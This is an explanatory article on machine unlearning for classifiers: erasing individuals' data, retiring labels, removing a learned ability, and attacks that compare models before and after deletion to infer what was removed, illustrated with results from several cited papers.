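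A person's images may also be spread over many labels. In a facial-expression classifier, the same person may appear under "smiling", "neutral" and "surprised". To erase their data, the operator has to remove a few images from each class, and zero accuracy on those images would then be a sign of damage. Most classes also contain data from many people, so a photographer's request to remove 20 pictures of cars from CIFAR-10 does not call for removing the whole "automobile" class.

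Finding all of a person's images can be the hardest part of meeting a deletion request. Gray and Smith note that training data may not be organised by person, so a developer might have to build a classifier to find what should be deleted. For faces, that could mean running face recognition on everyone in the dataset to honour one person's objection to it.

### Withdrawing a label

If the operator has a right to keep using the images and only wants to retire a label, blocking that label at the output is enough. For example, a shop that stops selling a product can remove that product's output from its classifier in a fraction of a second, and the rest of the network keeps what it learned from the product's photographs.

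Blocking does not help if the label was wrong and affected other classes. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* describes a text classifier trained to sort sentences into "toxic" and "normal", with toxic sentences about LGBTQ people deliberately mislabelled as normal. The classifier then labelled 78.06% of such test sentences as normal. Blocking the "normal" output would have made it useless. The paper's own method reduced that share to 14.29%, but accuracy on harmless sentences about the same people fell from 95.48% to 85.86%.

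### Removing an ability

If an operator wants a camera system to be unable to recognise a certain kind of object, blocking the label works as long as people can only query the system. Someone who can change the weights can restore the class, because the model still has the features needed to recognise it.

Retraining is not a complete answer either, because a retrained network's features still partly separate the missing class. Gray and Smith describe a similar problem in image generators, which may still be able to draw a copyrighted character even when trained entirely on images free of copyright.

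For this request, an unlearned network may need to do worse on the class than a retrained one. UNSIR with a class-mean head did worse in Gao and colleagues' probe tests, which is an advantage here, even though the method imitates retraining poorly. Adjusting the weights, preferably together with blocking the label, is therefore the most suitable of the four approaches. Nobody has proved how much effort restoring the ability would take, so the operator has to test this by trying to make the network relearn the class.

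### When the label and the concept differ

A label may be broader or narrower than the thing someone wants removed. Suppose a classifier has a single label "dog", and the operator wants to remove beagles. A network retrained without beagle photographs would still classify most beagles as dogs, because it has learned from other breeds. To prevent this, the operator would have to train the network to treat beagles as something other than dogs, which is false. If every breed has its own label, removing "beagle" is ordinary class removal, and a retrained network will probably label beagles as a similar hound. Even then, a photograph labelled "sofa" may show a beagle and remain in the retain set.

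*Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* tested this mismatch with a ResNet-18 on the version of CIFAR-100 that groups the 100 classes into 20 broader ones. The forget set was "aquarium fish", one of five kinds of fish that share the label "fish". The network had to stop labelling aquarium fish as "fish" but go on recognising the other four kinds. These are accuracies on test images:

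| Method | Aquarium fish | Other fish | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90.0% | 80.0% | 85.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 62.3% | 77.8% | 83.9% |
| SCRUB | 7.0% | 54.8% | 75.4% |
| SalUn | 3.0% | 34.9% | 71.8% |
| DELETE | 0.7% | 2.8% | 82.1% |
| The paper's method | 2.3% | 78.2% | 81.1% |

DELETE nearly destroyed the network's ability to recognise any fish. It trains the network to avoid the label "fish" on the forget images and uses no retained images, so nothing in the training preserves the network's ability to recognise sharks and trout. Average accuracy over all retained images fell only from 85.1% to 78.9%, which understates much of the damage because the other fish make up just 4% of those images.

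The paper's method works in two stages:

1. The program raises the loss on aquarium fish while keeping the loss on everything other than fish at its original level. It leaves out the other fish, because their gradients conflict with those of the aquarium fish.
2. It then trains on the other fish to restore their accuracy. From each update, it removes the parts that would change the loss on the aquarium fish or on everything else.

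In the second stage, keeping the average loss on aquarium fish constant is not enough. Suppose two images both have a loss of 5. If one falls to 0.1 and the other rises to 9.9, the average is still 5, but the network now recognises the first image with a probability of about 90%. The method therefore also penalises changes in the whole list of losses. It sorts the losses from before and after the update, a_i and b_i, and measures

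W₂ = √((1/N) Σ (a_i − b_i)²)

In the example, the distance is 4.9, so the penalty reflects a change that doesn't show up in the average. Without the penalty, accuracy on aquarium fish was 14.3% instead of 2.3%, although accuracy on the other fish was also higher, at 87.0%.

The results were similar when the experimenters removed dogs from the label "mammals" in a vision transformer. DELETE reduced accuracy on the other mammals from 94.95% to 37.33%, while the paper's method kept it at 91.27%. Another experiment used celebrity portraits, which a network sorted into four classes by sex and by whether the person was smiling. The forget set was the people in one class who were not young and wore no glasses. DELETE and gradient ascent reduced accuracy to zero for this group and for everyone else in the class. The paper's method reduced it from 81.37% to 25.48% for the group and from 89.93% to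 75.05% for the rest.

These experiments are about removing an ability. The paper aims for the lowest possible accuracy on the forget set, and its main results don't include a comparison with a retrained network. A network retrained without aquarium fish would probably still recognise many of them as fish. For an erasure request, the 62.3% accuracy left after fine-tuning might therefore be closer to the right result than the 2.3% left after the paper's method.

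Removing a class can also make a network worse at recognising similar classes, even when each has its own label. For example, one network stopped recognising maples after it lost the class "willow tree". Whatever the reason for the request, an operator should check the most similar retained classes separately.

### What two versions of a model reveal

Even exact retraining can't stop people from comparing the new model with the old one. If a face classifier publishes its list of names, anyone with both lists can see who has gone. Hiding the list may not be enough, as Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learn What You Want to Unlearn*, show with an attack that needs only the ability to query both models:

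1. Starting from random noise, the attacker adjusts ten artificial images for each class until the old model assigns them to that class with a probability of about 99.9%.
2. The attacker shows the same images to the new model.
3. For each class k, the attacker averages the fall in probability, p_k(old) − p_k(new), over its ten images. The class with the largest fall is the guess.

Hu and colleagues tested this on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, by removing each class in turn. After exact retraining, the attack identified nine of the ten removed classes. After an approximate method that takes a single gradient step, it identified all ten. When they removed only a tenth of a class, about five images, the attack identified three of the ten classes after retraining and nine after approximate unlearning. The models were fine-tuned on only 512 images, so the attack may work less well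 on larger datasets.

An attacker with the weights from both before and after the deletion may learn more. The difference between them approximates the gradient of the removed data, and the attacker can search for an image that produces a similar gradient. Hu and colleagues recovered recognisable pictures this way after approximate unlearning of one image. After retraining, the attack worked clearly only with tiny training sets, because random differences between two training runs hide most of the signal. When they removed 128 images at once, they could still make out some objects, but recovering individual pictures from a class of 5,000 should be much harder.

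Removing several classes together only partly hides which ones were removed. After Hu and colleagues removed three classes, the attack identified two of them, and after they removed five, it identified four. An operator could also refuse access to the old model, but cannot take back answers that users have saved or weights they have downloaded.

The comparison can expose people who never asked for removal. In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026) tested a standard membership inference attack on a ResNet-18 before and after retraining without some of its CIFAR-10 images. The attack identified 80.27% of the retained images as training data before the removal and about 91% or 93% afterwards (the paper gives both figures). Their own attack identified 96.13% by using the sum and difference of the two models' probabilities for each image's correct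 label.

These percentages count only retained images, so an attack that labeled every image a member would score 100%. A fairer test is whether the attack can tell retained, removed and unseen images apart. On CIFAR-100, Fu and colleagues' attack sorted 79.98% of images correctly after retraining, compared with 33% for guessing among three equal groups. Attacking each model separately and combining the answers sorted only 56.98% correctly, so much of the leak came from comparing the two models.
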